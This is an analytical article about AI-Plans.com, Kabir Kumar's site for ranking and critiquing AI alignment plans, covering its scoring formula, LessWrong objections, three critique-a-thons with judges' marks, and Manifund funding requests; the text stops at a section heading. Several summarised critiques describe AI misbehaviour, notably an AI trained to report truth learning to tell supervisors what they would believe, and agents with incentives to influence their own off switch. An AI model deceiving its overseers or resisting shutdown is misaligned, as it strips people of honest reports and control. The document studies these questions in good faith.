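# AI-Plans.com: Kabir Kumar's site for critiquing AI alignment plans, and its funding record on Manifund

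## The idea and the ranking system, 2023

Kabir Kumar founded the website AI-Plans.com in 2023 to collect and criticize proposals for making artificial intelligence safe. The idea was to let anyone write short assessments of the plans and to rank the plans by those assessments. Kumar ran the site with a small group of volunteers. The group also held prize contests and raised small sums from donors, and later turned to hackathons, a research program and legal events.

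AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and a system can perform well in training while having learned something other than what its developers wanted. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is and what to do about it. Kumar used the term "alignment plan" broadly, for any paper, post or research agenda that proposes a way to align AI, from a company's whole safety strategy to one person's blog post about a training method.

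Kumar launched the project on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI, where much alignment research first appears. Users vote on each other's posts and comments. These votes add up to a user's "karma", and users with more karma cast heavier votes. Kumar sought funding on Manifund, a website where projects publish funding requests and donors comment and give in public. Manifund's staff reported allocating $2 million in 2023 across dozens of projects, mainly in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources).

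### The founding argument

The founding post, *AI-Plans.com* (2023), appeared on LessWrong under the account name Iknownothing. Kumar identified himself as the founder in another thread there. He complained that alignment plans were scattered, and that a layperson had no easy way to find out what the current plan was for making AI safe or what was wrong with it. He thought aisafety.info, a general question-and-answer site about AI risk, was excellent but not much use for looking up a particular plan and its problems.

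The field was in fact sprawling. Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a separate attempt to list the field's work, covered large labs, lone researchers and loose networks of people, in categories that overlapped heavily. It was less clear that anyone could fix this in a few months. When Kumar posted a *Brief summary of ai-plans.com* on LessWrong, one commenter replied that any maturing field, including computer science, is slow to survey because many people are doing complicated research that can be very hard for others to understand. Kumar partly conceded the point. He had written that it takes a long time to get "an understanding" of who is doing what, and he changed this to "an idea".

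Kumar wrote that judging a plan is hard and can go wrong in many ways, but that judging a criticism "might be less complicated". Users would therefore judge only small claims about a plan, and the software would add up their judgments. His group later extended this argument, saying that writing a critique takes less work than devising a plan, and voting on a critique takes even less.

This argument is partly right. A reader with no opinion on whether one AI can safely supervise another can still check whether a plan's author has simply assumed that the supervisor is honest. But the argument only supports judging individual criticisms, not ranking plans. Adding up points for accurate criticisms measures a plan's quality only if the votes reflect how much each criticism matters, and Kumar's stated aim was to give the most points to the most accurate ones. An accurate criticism of a minor flaw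 could then earn as many points as one of a fatal flaw, and a plan with one fatal flaw could outrank a plan with four minor ones.

### Three stages

Kumar planned to build the site in three stages. Stage 1 was the compendium of most or all alignment plans and the criticisms people had made of them, and anyone could add to it. He was adding about five plans a day and expected to finish in one week. Stage 2 would add the voting and ranking, and he expected it to take 15 days, or a week if things went smoothly. Stage 3 would add monthly cash prizes, and he allowed two months for it. He said he still needed moderators, a lawyer for data protection and the prize terms, and the prize money.

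The first of these estimates does not fit his own target. In the *Brief summary*, Kumar reported over 50 plans on the site, with at least 20 more added every day, and said the team was working toward as many as 1000. At that rate, the remaining 950 would take nearly seven weeks. In a Manifund request from late 2023, also titled *AI-Plans.com*, he gave the total as over 180, and in January 2024 the group claimed only "100+".

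Kumar expected the ranking to help people make a case against weak plans, and perhaps push for regulation of the worst. It would also let engineers see which companies had the least problematic plans before taking a job. *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* asked who would want to work for the company at the bottom of the leaderboard. The prizes were meant to attract talented people who wanted some pay before trying alignment research. They were also meant to support an argument that if nobody claims a prize for a plan with fewer problems, the problem must be hard. That inference is shaky, because an unclaimed prize is evidence of difficulty only when the sum is large enough to tempt people who could win it and the judges can recognize a better plan.

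### How the ranking worked

Users wrote criticisms of plans and voted each other's criticisms up or down. These vote totals determined each plan's position in the ranking. Users could not vote on their own criticisms or directly on a plan.

Kumar adopted karma-weighted voting, in which users' votes counted for more if they had written criticisms that scored well. He said it would work somewhat like LessWrong's system. He worried about what he called LessWrong's "first vote problem", presumably the lasting advantage of people who arrive early, and considered having users spend karma past a certain age instead of letting it add weight to their votes. With a moderator's approval, established researchers could link an account on a platform such as OpenReview or the AI Alignment Forum and start with a slightly heavier vote.

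The obvious way to cheat such a system is for friends to upvote each other. Kumar proposed measuring the correlation between any two users' votes toward each other and treating a perfect or near-perfect correlation as suspicious. Alternatively, the system could automatically reduce the weight of two users' votes for each other once the correlation passed a threshold, though he thought this might be very complicated to code. This would also affect honest users, since two researchers who admire each other's work for good reasons would vote much like two who had agreed to trade upvotes.

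Authors could respond to criticisms by submitting a new version of their plan that quoted the ones they believed they had solved. Any criticism an author did not select would carry over automatically, on the assumption that it still applied. This is a sensible default, because authors cannot remove a criticism by ignoring it. However, the founding post includes no check on whether the selected criticisms have really been solved, so an author could select all of them and the new version would have none against it until critics returned.

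Kumar also wanted to steer critics toward neglected plans, but he changed his mind about how to do it. In the founding post, each plan had a "bounty" inversely proportional to its criticism points, and the plan with the highest bounty would win its author a prize in Stage 3, so the prize money would have gone to whoever had attracted the least criticism. In the *Even briefer summary*, a new plan started with a bounty of 0, and criticisms of low-bounty plans earned the most points. This rule is better because it rewards people for reading plans that others have neglected.

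The larger change was to the ranking itself. In the first design only criticisms counted, and the plan with the fewest criticism points stood at the top. By the time Kumar returned to the LessWrong thread, after the first critique-a-thon (a timed contest in which participants write critiques and judges award cash prizes), the site had two kinds of critique. A strength describes how a plan helps to solve alignment, and a vulnerability describes how it could fail. The new formula was:

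plan score = (sum of strength scores) − (sum of vulnerability scores)

The numbers in this example and the table are invented. A plan has two strengths, scoring 12 and 5, and two vulnerabilities, scoring 9 and 14. The strengths total 17 and the vulnerabilities 23, so the plan scores −6. The table compares it with a plan that nobody has examined and a third plan that has the same vulnerabilities but more popular strengths.

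| Plan | Strengths | Vulnerabilities | First design (lowest ranks first) | Later formula (highest ranks first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined, mixed reception | 12, 5 | 9, 14 | 23 | −6 |
| Unexamined | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Examined, good reception | 30, 10 | 9, 14 | 23 | +17 |

The unexamined plan beats the first plan under both rules. This analysis is based on the formula, not on records of how people behaved on the site. Under the first design, a plan that nobody had read had the best possible score, and attention could only lower it, unless voters pushed a criticism below zero. The later formula partly fixes this, since the third plan can now rank above the unread one. But a score of 0 can still belong either to a plan that no one has opened or to one that dozens of people have studied and found evenly balanced. And because the formula adds scores instead of averaging them, the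 result depends on how many people vote. If twice as many people with the same opinions voted, the first plan's score would fall from −6 to −12, though no one would have learned anything new about it.

Read literally, the formula also adds 3 points to a plan when voters push one of its vulnerabilities down to −3, because subtracting a negative number raises the total. A plan's supporters could exploit this by filing a silly objection for everyone to vote down. Setting a minimum of zero for each vulnerability's score would prevent this.

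Someone who wanted to do well under these rules would post an obscure plan, or one too vague to attack. By January 2024, every new plan started at the top of the site's list. That may help critics find new plans, and the bounty rule also steers critics toward them, but a visitor who assumes the top plans are the best would be badly misled. In an early Manifund request, *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, Kumar warned that someone rich but incautious might see a promising plan in first place and spend heavily on using it to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. That danger is greater if a plan no one has checked can rank first.

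### The objections on LessWrong

The most substantial criticism came from Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who liked the idea and said so.

Some of Ruby's objections were practical. The site needed the right people to add content, criticize the plans and keep it all current, and those people had to keep coming back. Email reminders might help. Voting could lift the better criticisms only if the first voters had good judgment, which a new site can't guarantee. Karma weighting makes this problem worse, because the first voters decide whose votes will count for more later. Ruby also predicted that many authors, perhaps most, would find the criticisms annoying and irrelevant, and might not want to be ranked. Other people might post plans on their behalf.

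Ruby doubted that Kumar could build so many pieces before he had users, and advised him to start with whatever was most likely to fail. Ruby also suggested a simpler option, in which somebody competent would collect the plans in the LessWrong wiki, with one overview document and a page for each plan linking to discussions of it. LessWrong already had karma, spam control and many readers interested in alignment. Ruby joked about having no self-interest in this suggestion. The wiki looks like the better first experiment, since it would have tested whether anyone wanted a compendium before anyone had to write a voting system.

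Ruby also objected to the design itself, because many plans take far more context to understand than they seem to. Ruby gave the example of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals, according to at least one person, made decent sense only after many hours of talking with him. Ruby was unsure whether even the 200-page document on "eliciting latent knowledge", a proposal about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, had fully conveyed its ideas. If plans need that much context, useful criticism has to come from people close to the work, and an open website mostly attracts people who are not. In Ruby's version of such a feature, authors would list what a reader needed to know before engaging with the plan.

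The other concerned the site's two basic categories, plans and criticisms. Much alignment work investigates a narrow topic that might one day be useful to a plan, but is not itself a plan. And much criticism takes the form "you assume X, but it's not clear X is true", where the right response is to investigate X, not to rewrite the plan to avoid it. Ruby suggested trying, as an exercise, to fit the MIRI dialogues into the format. These are long written debates between researchers with very different views, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization.

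Kumar responded to the point about context by writing that if readers cannot understand a plan without talking to its author, that is "a vulnerability in communication". He said a serious plan should make clear what it is, which problems it aims to solve, why, and how. Failing to do so was "silly for any serious strategy", and on AI-Plans.com a critic could point out the gap and the author could fix it. He also reported that the first critique-a-thon had drawn more than 40 submissions and produced a shared list of common vulnerabilities.

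This is a fair standard for authors, especially when a great deal might depend on the plan, but it does not address Ruby's point. The 200-page document was an attempt to write everything down, and Ruby still doubted that it had worked. A plan that is clear to specialists can also confuse the volunteers who vote on its critiques, so a critique based on a misreading can win upvotes from people who share it. The change to strengths and vulnerabilities did not fix the problem with the categories, since "you assume X" still had to be entered as a defect of the plan.

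Kumar heard more basic doubts in private conversations. After Austin Chen of Manifund declined to fund the compendium from his regrantor budget, money he could grant at his own discretion, Kumar replied on the request's page that almost every alignment researcher he had talked to was enthusiastic. He counted two sceptics, who held that alignment is impossible or that it is basically impossible to judge a plan because nobody can test it. He called these very important points and said he was looking into them seriously.

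If alignment is impossible, every plan on the site fails and their ranking hardly matters, although the critiques might still show people why the plans fail. The doubt about testing is more awkward for Kumar, because it also applies to his premise that criticisms are easier to judge than plans. Whether a vulnerability is real often depends on what an AI would do under the plan, and voters cannot test that either. Readers can still judge some critiques without building anything, such as those that point out a contradiction or a missing step.

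## The first two critique-a-thons and the first Manifund requests, 2023

In his first Manifund request, *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, Kumar asked donors to fund the site itself. He planned to spend 20% of the money each on a developer, moderators and prizes, 15% each on a lawyer and a red team (people who look for ways to break or abuse a system), and 10% on a tester.

Austin Chen declined to fund this, doubting that many people would use the site. Chen wrote that sites meant to coordinate a field are very hard to start because they are of little use until many people have joined, and that even a good idea would not attract enough users if its founder had no connections or track record. Hundreds of users, or a few very passionate ones, might have changed Chen's mind. Chen advised Kumar to concentrate on becoming a better software developer, and suggested that if he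 was set on working in AI safety, he could write criticisms of individual plans and post them on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

Kumar decided to pay other people to write critiques. In the LessWrong thread under *AI-Plans.com*, he said the project had grown out of an idea for a hackathon to disprove alignment plans. A contest also suited a site with few users, since it gave people a reason to visit before there was much to read.

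### The August contest

The first critique-a-thon began on August 1, 2023 and lasted ten days. For the first two days, participants compiled a shared list of ways alignment plans could fail, drawing on existing research and their own ideas. On August 3 and 4, each participant chose a few plans and checked them against the list. They could label up to five vulnerabilities in each plan, and for each label they had to point to evidence in the plan and state their confidence as a percentage.

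From the 5th to the 8th, participants debated the labels in pairs. For example, if a plan relied on one AI to check another's work, a participant might have labeled it "assumes the checker is honest" with 70% confidence. That participant would argue that the flaw was real, and a partner would question it. They would swap sides on the 6th and change partners on the 8th. Participants spent the last two days checking their partners' reasoning for bad logic, doubtful assumptions and missing evidence. Kumar allowed a week for judging.

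In *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* (2023), which announced a later contest, Kumar explained the swap as a way for a participant who knew less about a topic to borrow the other person's points the next day and find out how to answer them. This partly addresses Ruby's worry that outsiders lack the context to criticize plans well. It only helps if one of the two has that context, because two newcomers could argue both sides for days without noticing that they had misread the plan.

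Kumar set out five criteria for the judges:

- **Accuracy:** the critique represents the plan correctly.
- **Precision:** it identifies a specific problem that someone could assess or refute.
- **Communication:** it is clear and concise, with little specialist language.
- **Evidence:** it rests on reasoning and evidence instead of speculation.
- **Novelty:** it raises an issue that others have not covered.

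None of these criteria measures how much the problem matters, which is also a weakness of the site's ranking. A schedule that Kumar posted on Manifund gave a slightly different list, with "insight" in place of precision and novelty, and judges could perhaps have counted importance as part of insight. The novelty rule also conflicts somewhat with the shared checklist, which encouraged everyone to look for the same problems.

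### The $500 request

Kumar asked for $500 in prize money on Manifund: $200 for first place, $125 for second, $75 for third and $50 for each of two honorable mentions. The judges would be Kumar, members of his team and a few alignment researchers. As evidence that he could run a project, he wrote that he had helped a start-up grow from door-to-door selling to three branches and thousands of customers. He thought the contest was most likely to fail because of low participation and poor submissions, but considered this fairly unlikely because at least ten people had signed up on the day he announced it.

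Chen approved this request because it was within Manifund's scope and seemed unlikely to cause harm. He had applied a much higher standard as a possible donor, so the approval does not show that he had changed his mind about the site. He praised Kumar's energy and was curious to see a retrospective.

Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, thought regrantors should find the request easy to approve and advised Kumar to ask for more prize money. Kumar replied that more than 13 people had already joined without a prize, and that he wanted the best chance of having any prize to offer. He was willing to increase the fund if donors wanted to add to it, but thought that at some point it might make more sense to pay the researchers who were judging.

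Kumar's Manifund account records a $500 donation to the prize fund, which he later said came from AI Safety Strategy. He also reported 20 sign-ups, apparently before the contest opened.

### What the August contest produced

Afterward Kumar reported on LessWrong that participants had submitted and refined more than 40 critiques and finalized 11 of them. If all 20 people who signed up took part, that is about two critiques each. The rules allowed five per plan, so either most people wrote far fewer than the limit or many never started. There were five prizes, enough for nearly half of the finalized critiques.

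Kumar was still looking for judges, and asked LessWrong readers to help assess the remaining 11 critiques. He had already had help from Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT in the group of Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety; Aishwarya G, who helped teach an AI governance course at BlueDot Impact, a training organization; and some independent alignment researchers. The shortage suggests that Kumar had been right to think about paying judges, since participants had produced critiques faster than he could find experts to read them.

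Kumar called the shared list from the contest's first two days the "Broad List of Vulnerabilities". He told Chen that several people had found it useful and easy to use, and were confused that nobody had made one before. But the well-known alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger had published similar lists, and Kumar included both in his suggested reading for the September contest. Yudkowsky's long list gave reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and Hubinger's compared 11 proposals for building safe AI. A shorter checklist for labeling other people's plans could still have been new, and beginners would probably find it easier to use than Yudkowsky's essay.

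Kumar sent his message about the list in reply to Chen's comment about a retrospective. He was enthusiastic, but he didn't say how many of the 20 had finished or what the plans' authors thought of the critiques. Those facts would have helped a donor decide whether to pay for a second contest.

### The September contest

Kumar held the second critique-a-thon in the second half of September, with twice the prize money.

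| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Prize fund | $500 | $1,000 |
| First, second and third prizes | $200, $125, $75 | $400, $250, $150 |
| Honorable mentions | two of $50 | two of $100 |
| Types of critique | vulnerabilities | strengths and vulnerabilities |
| Planned time for judging | one week | two weeks |
| Submissions, according to Kumar | over 40 | over 70 |

Participants now began by improving the list of vulnerabilities and writing a matching list of strengths. Most of the reading Kumar suggested for this stage was about problems, so they had less material for the strengths. They could still attach at most five labels to a plan, but these could now be strengths as well as vulnerabilities.

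The debates were more even in September than in August. In August, participants had changed partners only on the last day of debating, which left no time to swap sides with the new partner. In September they spent two days with each of two partners and swapped sides with each. Each pair then wrote a short summary of the position they had reached. This was an improvement, because a critique now had to survive two people's objections, and the judges could read an agreed summary instead of a record of an argument. Kumar's timetable put the final feedback stage on the same two days as the second round of debates, but he had announced that the contest would run until the 27th, so he probably meant the feedback for the last two days.

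Kumar reported more than 70 submissions, and wrote soon afterward that submissions had "grown by 75% with each round". Going from 40 to 70 is a 75% rise, but there had been only two contests, so this was a single increase. Both counts are also minimums. Between the contests, he had doubled the prize fund and added a second type of critique, either of which could explain the rise. The fund came to at most $12.50 per submission in August and $14.29 in September, so submissions grew more slowly than the prize fund.

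The number of submissions is also a poor guide to how many people took part, since one person could send in many. Someone who had entered the previous contest wrote in *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* that engagement had been "very low", and meant this as encouragement because low turnout made the prizes easier to win. The writer had no obvious motive to play down the site's popularity, having helped it a little and admitted to probably being biased toward optimism. A small group that wrote several critiques each would fit both this remark and Kumar's figure.

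*Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* linked to winning critiques from August and September as models for new entrants. Readers could therefore judge the best work themselves, which is more informative than counting submissions.

### Interest from researchers

Throughout 2023 Kumar told donors that alignment researchers were interested in the site. On the page of his first request he named Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks, whom he listed under Elon Musk's company xAI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI. In the August request he added Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He also mentioned a call with Kat Woods, who he said really wanted the site to exist, and interest from the head of Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons.

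Donors had little reason to give these names much weight. Kumar did not say what any of these people had done with the site. He had been writing to researchers for less than a week when he first reported such interest, and a busy professor may call a project interesting just to be polite.

In his reply to Chen, Kumar also counted four alignment researchers who were "very interested" and described what each was doing. One was posting his own plans on the site, another had asked Kumar to post one, a third, Jonathan Ng, had joined the team, and the fourth was writing a plan that could go on the site later. Four people are far fewer than Chen's hundreds of users, but one or two of them might have qualified as passionate. Seth Herd, a researcher in cognitive psychology and neuroscience at the University of Colorado Boulder, took part in the August contest and later became an adviser. His participation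 is better evidence than a friendly email, because the contest involved up to ten days of work.

Kumar's clearest example of a reader using the site was Kristen W. Carlson, an alignment researcher who told him she liked it and had found several papers there. She was probably also the unnamed researcher in *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* who had found useful papers. Her experience is some evidence that a compendium is useful, but not that the ranking is, since a plain list of links might have served her equally well. In these reports, Kumar gave no example of an author changing a plan because of a critique, or of anyone using the ranking to choose an employer or oppose a plan, as he had hoped people would.

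The former contestant who was optimistic about the project still called the site "very rough" and unusable for quickly checking whether an approach was worth the effort. They hoped more critiques and votes would fix this, but thought the project might fail to gain momentum.

### The $10,000 request

After the September contest, Kumar asked Manifund's donors for $10,000. Most of it would pay developers and the team to maintain and publicize the site, and the rest would go to prizes. He said the aim was to "drastically improve the rate of Alignment research" by ranking plans and making it easier to give feedback on them and judge their quality.

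By then the two contests had together drawn more than 110 submissions. Kumar said the team removed names from entries so that judges would consider only the critiques. Student societies at the universities of Edinburgh, Warwick and Victoria were going to join the next contest. Besides Park and Herd, his advisers included Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI unit at EffiSciences and a training bootcamp called ML4Good, and Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, which helps people start research projects.

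Kumar also wrote that he was in touch with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and Oxford, and that all of them had been enthusiastic so far. The only past funding he listed was the $500 for the August prizes. He later reported that a private donor had given the group £4,000 (about $5,000), of which $2,000 went toward prizes for the second and third contests. He either received that money after writing the request or left it out.

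The request was weakest in its assessment of risk. Kumar thought the project was unlikely to fail, and said the most probable cause would be the sudden loss of a key team member. In August he had at least mentioned low participation and poor submissions. Chen had already warned him of the more obvious risk that too few researchers would use the site. Two contests with cash prizes could not show whether people would write critiques without pay. A donor deciding whether to give $10,000 needed to know how many people visited and voted between contests.

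William Baird, a self-described AI safety advocate, commented that the project offered researchers an efficient way to compare plans. His only recorded gift to AI-Plans was $370 for a new request in January 2024. Kumar's account lists just two gifts after the August prize money, both for that January request, so the $10,000 request appears to have raised nothing on Manifund.

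## The December 2023 critique-a-thon and the January 2024 Manifund grant

A private donor's gift helped Kabir Kumar hold a third critique-a-thon from December 16 to 18, 2023. He recruited better-known judges for this one, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher. Peter S. Park and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, both advisers to AI-Plans, also judged, as did an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* had announced that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would judge communication, but the published results contain no marks from him.

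### The three days

Until midnight on the 16th, anyone could add strengths and vulnerabilities to the plans on the site. The people who added the most won $100, $60 and $40. Critiques with a negative vote score did not count, but those with no votes did, so if few people voted, someone could have won by posting many weak critiques.

Contestants spent the next two days debating in pairs. Each pair picked a plan that already had critiques and argued over whether a particular strength or vulnerability was real. They swapped sides on the second day and wrote up the result for the judges, with prizes of $400, $250 and $150. In September, contestants had debated for four days with two partners, so the December critiques were tested less.

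Kumar published 15 critiques of eight plans, credited to ten people. In January he told donors that participation had continued to increase. He had reported 70 submissions for September, but the two counts may not be comparable, since the August contestants had finalized only 11 of their 40. He published the judges' marks and many of their comments next to the critiques, which gave donors much more information than a count of submissions.

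### How the entries scored

The judges again read the entries without the authors' names. Most judges gave each critique a mark out of ten for accuracy and another for communication, but Soares gave a single mark. The table shows the marks for six of the critiques, with accuracy first where a judge gave two. Kumar did not publish the last column, which averages each judge's marks and then averages across judges.

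| Author and subject | Ramana Kumar | Park | Segerie | Soares | Anonymous | Published mean | Mean by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenzo Venieri, learning from preferences | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5 | 5, 9 | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| NicholasKees and janus, Cyborgism | none | 9.5, 9 | 7, 4 | 5 | none | 6.9 | 6.58 |
| Alvin, side effects of powerful agents | 8.5, 8 | 9, 6 | none | 2 | none | 6.7 | 5.92 |
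| Alvin, off-switch incentives | 8, 6 | 8, 8 | none | 2 | none | 6.4 | 5.67 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic, weak-to-strong generalization | 9, 9 | none | 7, 7 | 2 | 4, 6 | 6.286 | 5.75 |
| Alvin, provably safe systems | none | withdrew | 8.5, 8 | 0 | none | 5.5 | 4.13 |

Venieri won with a critique of a DeepMind paper on training language models from human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The DeepMind paper proposed a method called IPO, which has no separate reward model and limits how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Venieri argued that this could reduce the problem of models exploiting a faulty reward model. He also listed problems it would leave unsolved, such as whose preferences to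 use, and said it would probably make it harder to find out what values the system had learned, because there would be no separate reward model to inspect.

Second place went to NicholasKees and janus for a critique of *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 proposal to speed up alignment research with AI tools that keep a person in control of the work. LessWrong credits the proposal to the same two names, so they were apparently criticizing their own plan. Someone else may instead have entered a critique based on the proposal's section on failure modes, and Kumar credited NicholasKees and janus.

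There is nothing wrong with authors criticizing their own work, and Ruby had argued that useful criticism has to come from people close to a plan. But authors also have a reason to pick flaws they think they can fix, and the judges could not easily allow for that because the organizers had removed the names. Park took more care over his own conflicts of interest. He declined to mark two critiques, one of a paper co-written by Max Tegmark, his postdoctoral mentor, and one whose only reference was a paper Park had co-written.

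The third prize is harder to reconcile with the scores. Kumar announced that Momom2 and AIPanic had the third-highest mean score, 6.286, but the marks he published give Alvin 6.7 and 6.4 for two critiques of one paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Alvin's better critique still leads, by 5.92 to 5.75, when the scores are averaged by judge. Kumar may have applied some other rule, or he may have made a mistake.

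The 6.286 itself is correct as a mean of all the marks:

(9 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 2 + 4 + 6) / 7 = 44 / 7 ≈ 6.286

But under this method a judge who gives two marks counts twice as much as a judge who gives one. Ramana Kumar, Segerie and the anonymous judge each supplied two of the seven marks, and Soares, who liked the critique least, supplied one. If each judge counts equally, the score drops by about half a point:

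(9 + 7 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 23 / 4 = 5.75

The panels also differed from entry to entry, and some judges were much more generous than others. Ramana Kumar's marks averaged 7.9 and Park's 7.1, against 5.4 for Segerie, 4.8 for the anonymous judge and 2.5 for Soares. The two critiques of DeepMind's *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* scored 4 and 2.5, and only Segerie and Soares marked them. Those critiques may well have been weak, but no generous judge marked either one. Kabir Kumar could have corrected for this by having every judge mark every entry, or by comparing each mark with that judge's average.

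### One paper, two critiques

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested whether a weaker AI could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The researchers trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, some of which were wrong, and the strong model often did better than the weak one.

Momom2 and AIPanic thought this justified more research but was not a solution to alignment. They praised the paper for its modest claims and for giving researchers a practical way to test ideas. They were less impressed by its benchmarks, considered the chess one almost irrelevant because chess is a narrow task, and suspected that some of the test material was in the models' training data. They also objected to an adjustment that encourages the strong model to keep its own confident answers when they differ from its teacher's, because it relies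 on the teacher's intended task being easier to learn than its particular mistakes. They were unsure whether later work could improve much on these early results.

Segerie agreed with their analysis apart from some minor points. Soares thought they were wrong about chess and had missed the important questions, such as which of the hard problems the method might help with and how it would apply to AI that could kill everyone. The anonymous judge, by contrast, thought they were far too pessimistic about a method in which the strong model had not simply copied the weak one's errors.

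A contestant called Tetraspace criticized the same paper for neglecting manipulation. An AI trained to say whether statements are true could learn to report what it believes or what its supervisor would believe. When the supervisor judges correctly, both strategies give the same answers, so training on those cases doesn't favor either one. The answers differ only when the AI knows something the supervisor doesn't, which is when people most need it to be honest.

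Tetraspace's critique scored only 3.583. Segerie found it unclear, and the anonymous judge objected to its central concepts, arguing that the question was which behaviors neural networks are most disposed to learn. But Soares gave it 3 and the prize-winner 2, because it at least attempted the deeper problem. The other three judges all preferred the prize-winner. Because the judges ranked the two critiques differently, adjusting for generous or harsh marking would not have resolved their disagreement.

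### The complaint about shallowness

Soares scored 14 of the 15 critiques, none above 5. He repeatedly called them shallow or superficial and said they had too little about "notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for keeping AI from killing everyone. He thought Venieri's was a real critique and a good summary, but short-sighted.

Soares also described what a deeper critique would look like. *Path-Specific Objectives* proposes designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing sensitive things, such as its own off switch. Alvin objected that the method relies on some parts of the world staying the same unless the AI deliberately tries to change them, and that a powerful enough AI could wreck them as a side effect. Soares wanted a critic either to find clever ways the proposed goals could fail or to show step by step why there could be none. That comes close to original research,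 which is a lot to ask of volunteers with two days.

Park gave the same critique 9 for accuracy because it identified an important pitfall, but took marks off for communication because it assumed readers already knew the paper. He praised Venieri for summarizing the IPO paper briefly but thoroughly, including both its promise and its pitfalls. He seems to have judged critiques by whether they would help somebody understand a paper, while Soares judged them by whether they had found the reason a plan would fail. Park's standard makes sense for a site meant to help newcomers, but a site that ranks plans for preventing a catastrophe also needs something like Soares's.

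The judges disagreed most on *Provably safe systems*, in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for building only AI that is mathematically proven to meet safety requirements. Alvin replied that a proof covers a simplified description of the world, which can differ from the real one. His example was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads one part of a computer's memory so often that it changes data stored next to it. A proof about the software would miss this unless it also described the physics of the memory chip. He conceded that proofs are the most reliable tool when their assumptions hold, and suggested keeping the AI inside a controlled computer environment to protect those assumptions. He also doubted that anyone could complete a proof for a long series of actions in a complicated setting, and thought proving a system "sufficiently" safe might be more realistic.

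Segerie gave this 8.5 for accuracy and 8 for communication, and said only that it could be more technical. Soares gave it 0 for accuracy. He thought the correct objection was that no statement about a capable AI, even if proved, would convince people that the AI was safe.

Both objections could be right, since people might not know what to prove, and whatever they did prove might not describe the real machine. Soares also did not identify anything false in what Alvin had written, so a zero for accuracy seems too harsh. He apparently used the accuracy mark to say that Alvin had chosen the wrong problem. The mean of 5.5 doesn't show this, and a visitor could easily conclude from it that the judges had found the critique mediocre.

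### Are critiques easier to judge?

The founding post, *AI-Plans.com*, had suggested that judging a criticism might be simpler than judging a plan. The December marks offer little support for this. Part of the disagreement came from the scoring, which had no separate mark for importance, so Soares could not mark a critique as correct but unimportant. Some contestants had estimated how important their points would be if true, on a scale of 0 to 100, but the published means did not use these figures.

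It would not have removed the disagreement about accuracy, though. Ramana Kumar gave the weak-to-strong critique 9 for accuracy, and the anonymous judge gave it 4. They gave Venieri's winning entry 9 and 5, respectively, and the anonymous judge said several of its claims were false or ungrounded.

The judges' comments suggest why this happened. Segerie gave 3 for accuracy to a critique of *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from another model, for not recognizing how innovative the method was. He also gave 3 to a favorable critique of *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, and remarked that he thought the paper was useless. The anonymous judge's complaint about pessimism was also an opinion about OpenAI's method. In each case the judge marked the critique against a view of the plan they had already formed. If experts do this, ordinary voters on the site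 probably do too, in which case judging critiques still requires judging plans.

This evidence comes from 15 critiques and five judges, who weren't asked to mark the plans themselves and might have disagreed about those even more. They did agree on some things. Soares gave his two highest marks to the entries that took first and second place, and he and Segerie both had a low opinion of Tetraspace's critique of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Experts could perhaps pick out the best and worst critiques reasonably well, but that wasn't enough for the site's formula, which also added up the scores of every critique in between.

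### The January 2024 request

In January 2024 Kumar asked Manifund's donors for $20,000, twice what he had asked for in the autumn. He said he would spend it on prizes and on paying team members, but gave no breakdown. His list of co-founders included himself as director and writer, Nathan as project manager and head of quality, Koi as back-end developer and security specialist, and Marvel as a developer. He said that six developers had joined, so a shortage of talent no longer held up development, and that they were rebuilding the site. The new version would let users comment on individual critiques and annotate plans without opening a separate account.

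The December contest was part of Kumar's case. He wrote that the group had been the first to release detailed critiques of OpenAI's paper and of recent DeepMind papers, and that the contests had been very successful at producing high-quality critiques. Park's marks support the claim about quality, but Soares's do not. Kumar did not say whether the researchers who wrote the papers had read the critiques. That would have been better evidence, because the site promised researchers faster feedback.

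The two risks he named were poor coordination within the team and a site design that didn't fit its mission. He called failure "extremely unlikely" because the team was coordinating very well. As in the autumn, he didn't mention that few researchers might use the site.

Kumar reported "100+" plans, after reporting over 180 in his autumn request, *AI-Plans.com*. "100+" is still literally true of 180, but he didn't explain the lower figure, and none of the donors who commented asked about it. The team may have removed duplicates or weak entries, or Kumar may have reused an old description, since he had reported over 100 in the summer, in *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $500 Prize Fund Proposal*.

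According to the January request, there were more than 150 critiques. That is an average of about 1.5 per plan if there were 100 plans, or fewer than one if there were 180. Many plans must have had one critique or none, so a single contestant's opinion could decide where a plan ranked.

### Who gave, and why

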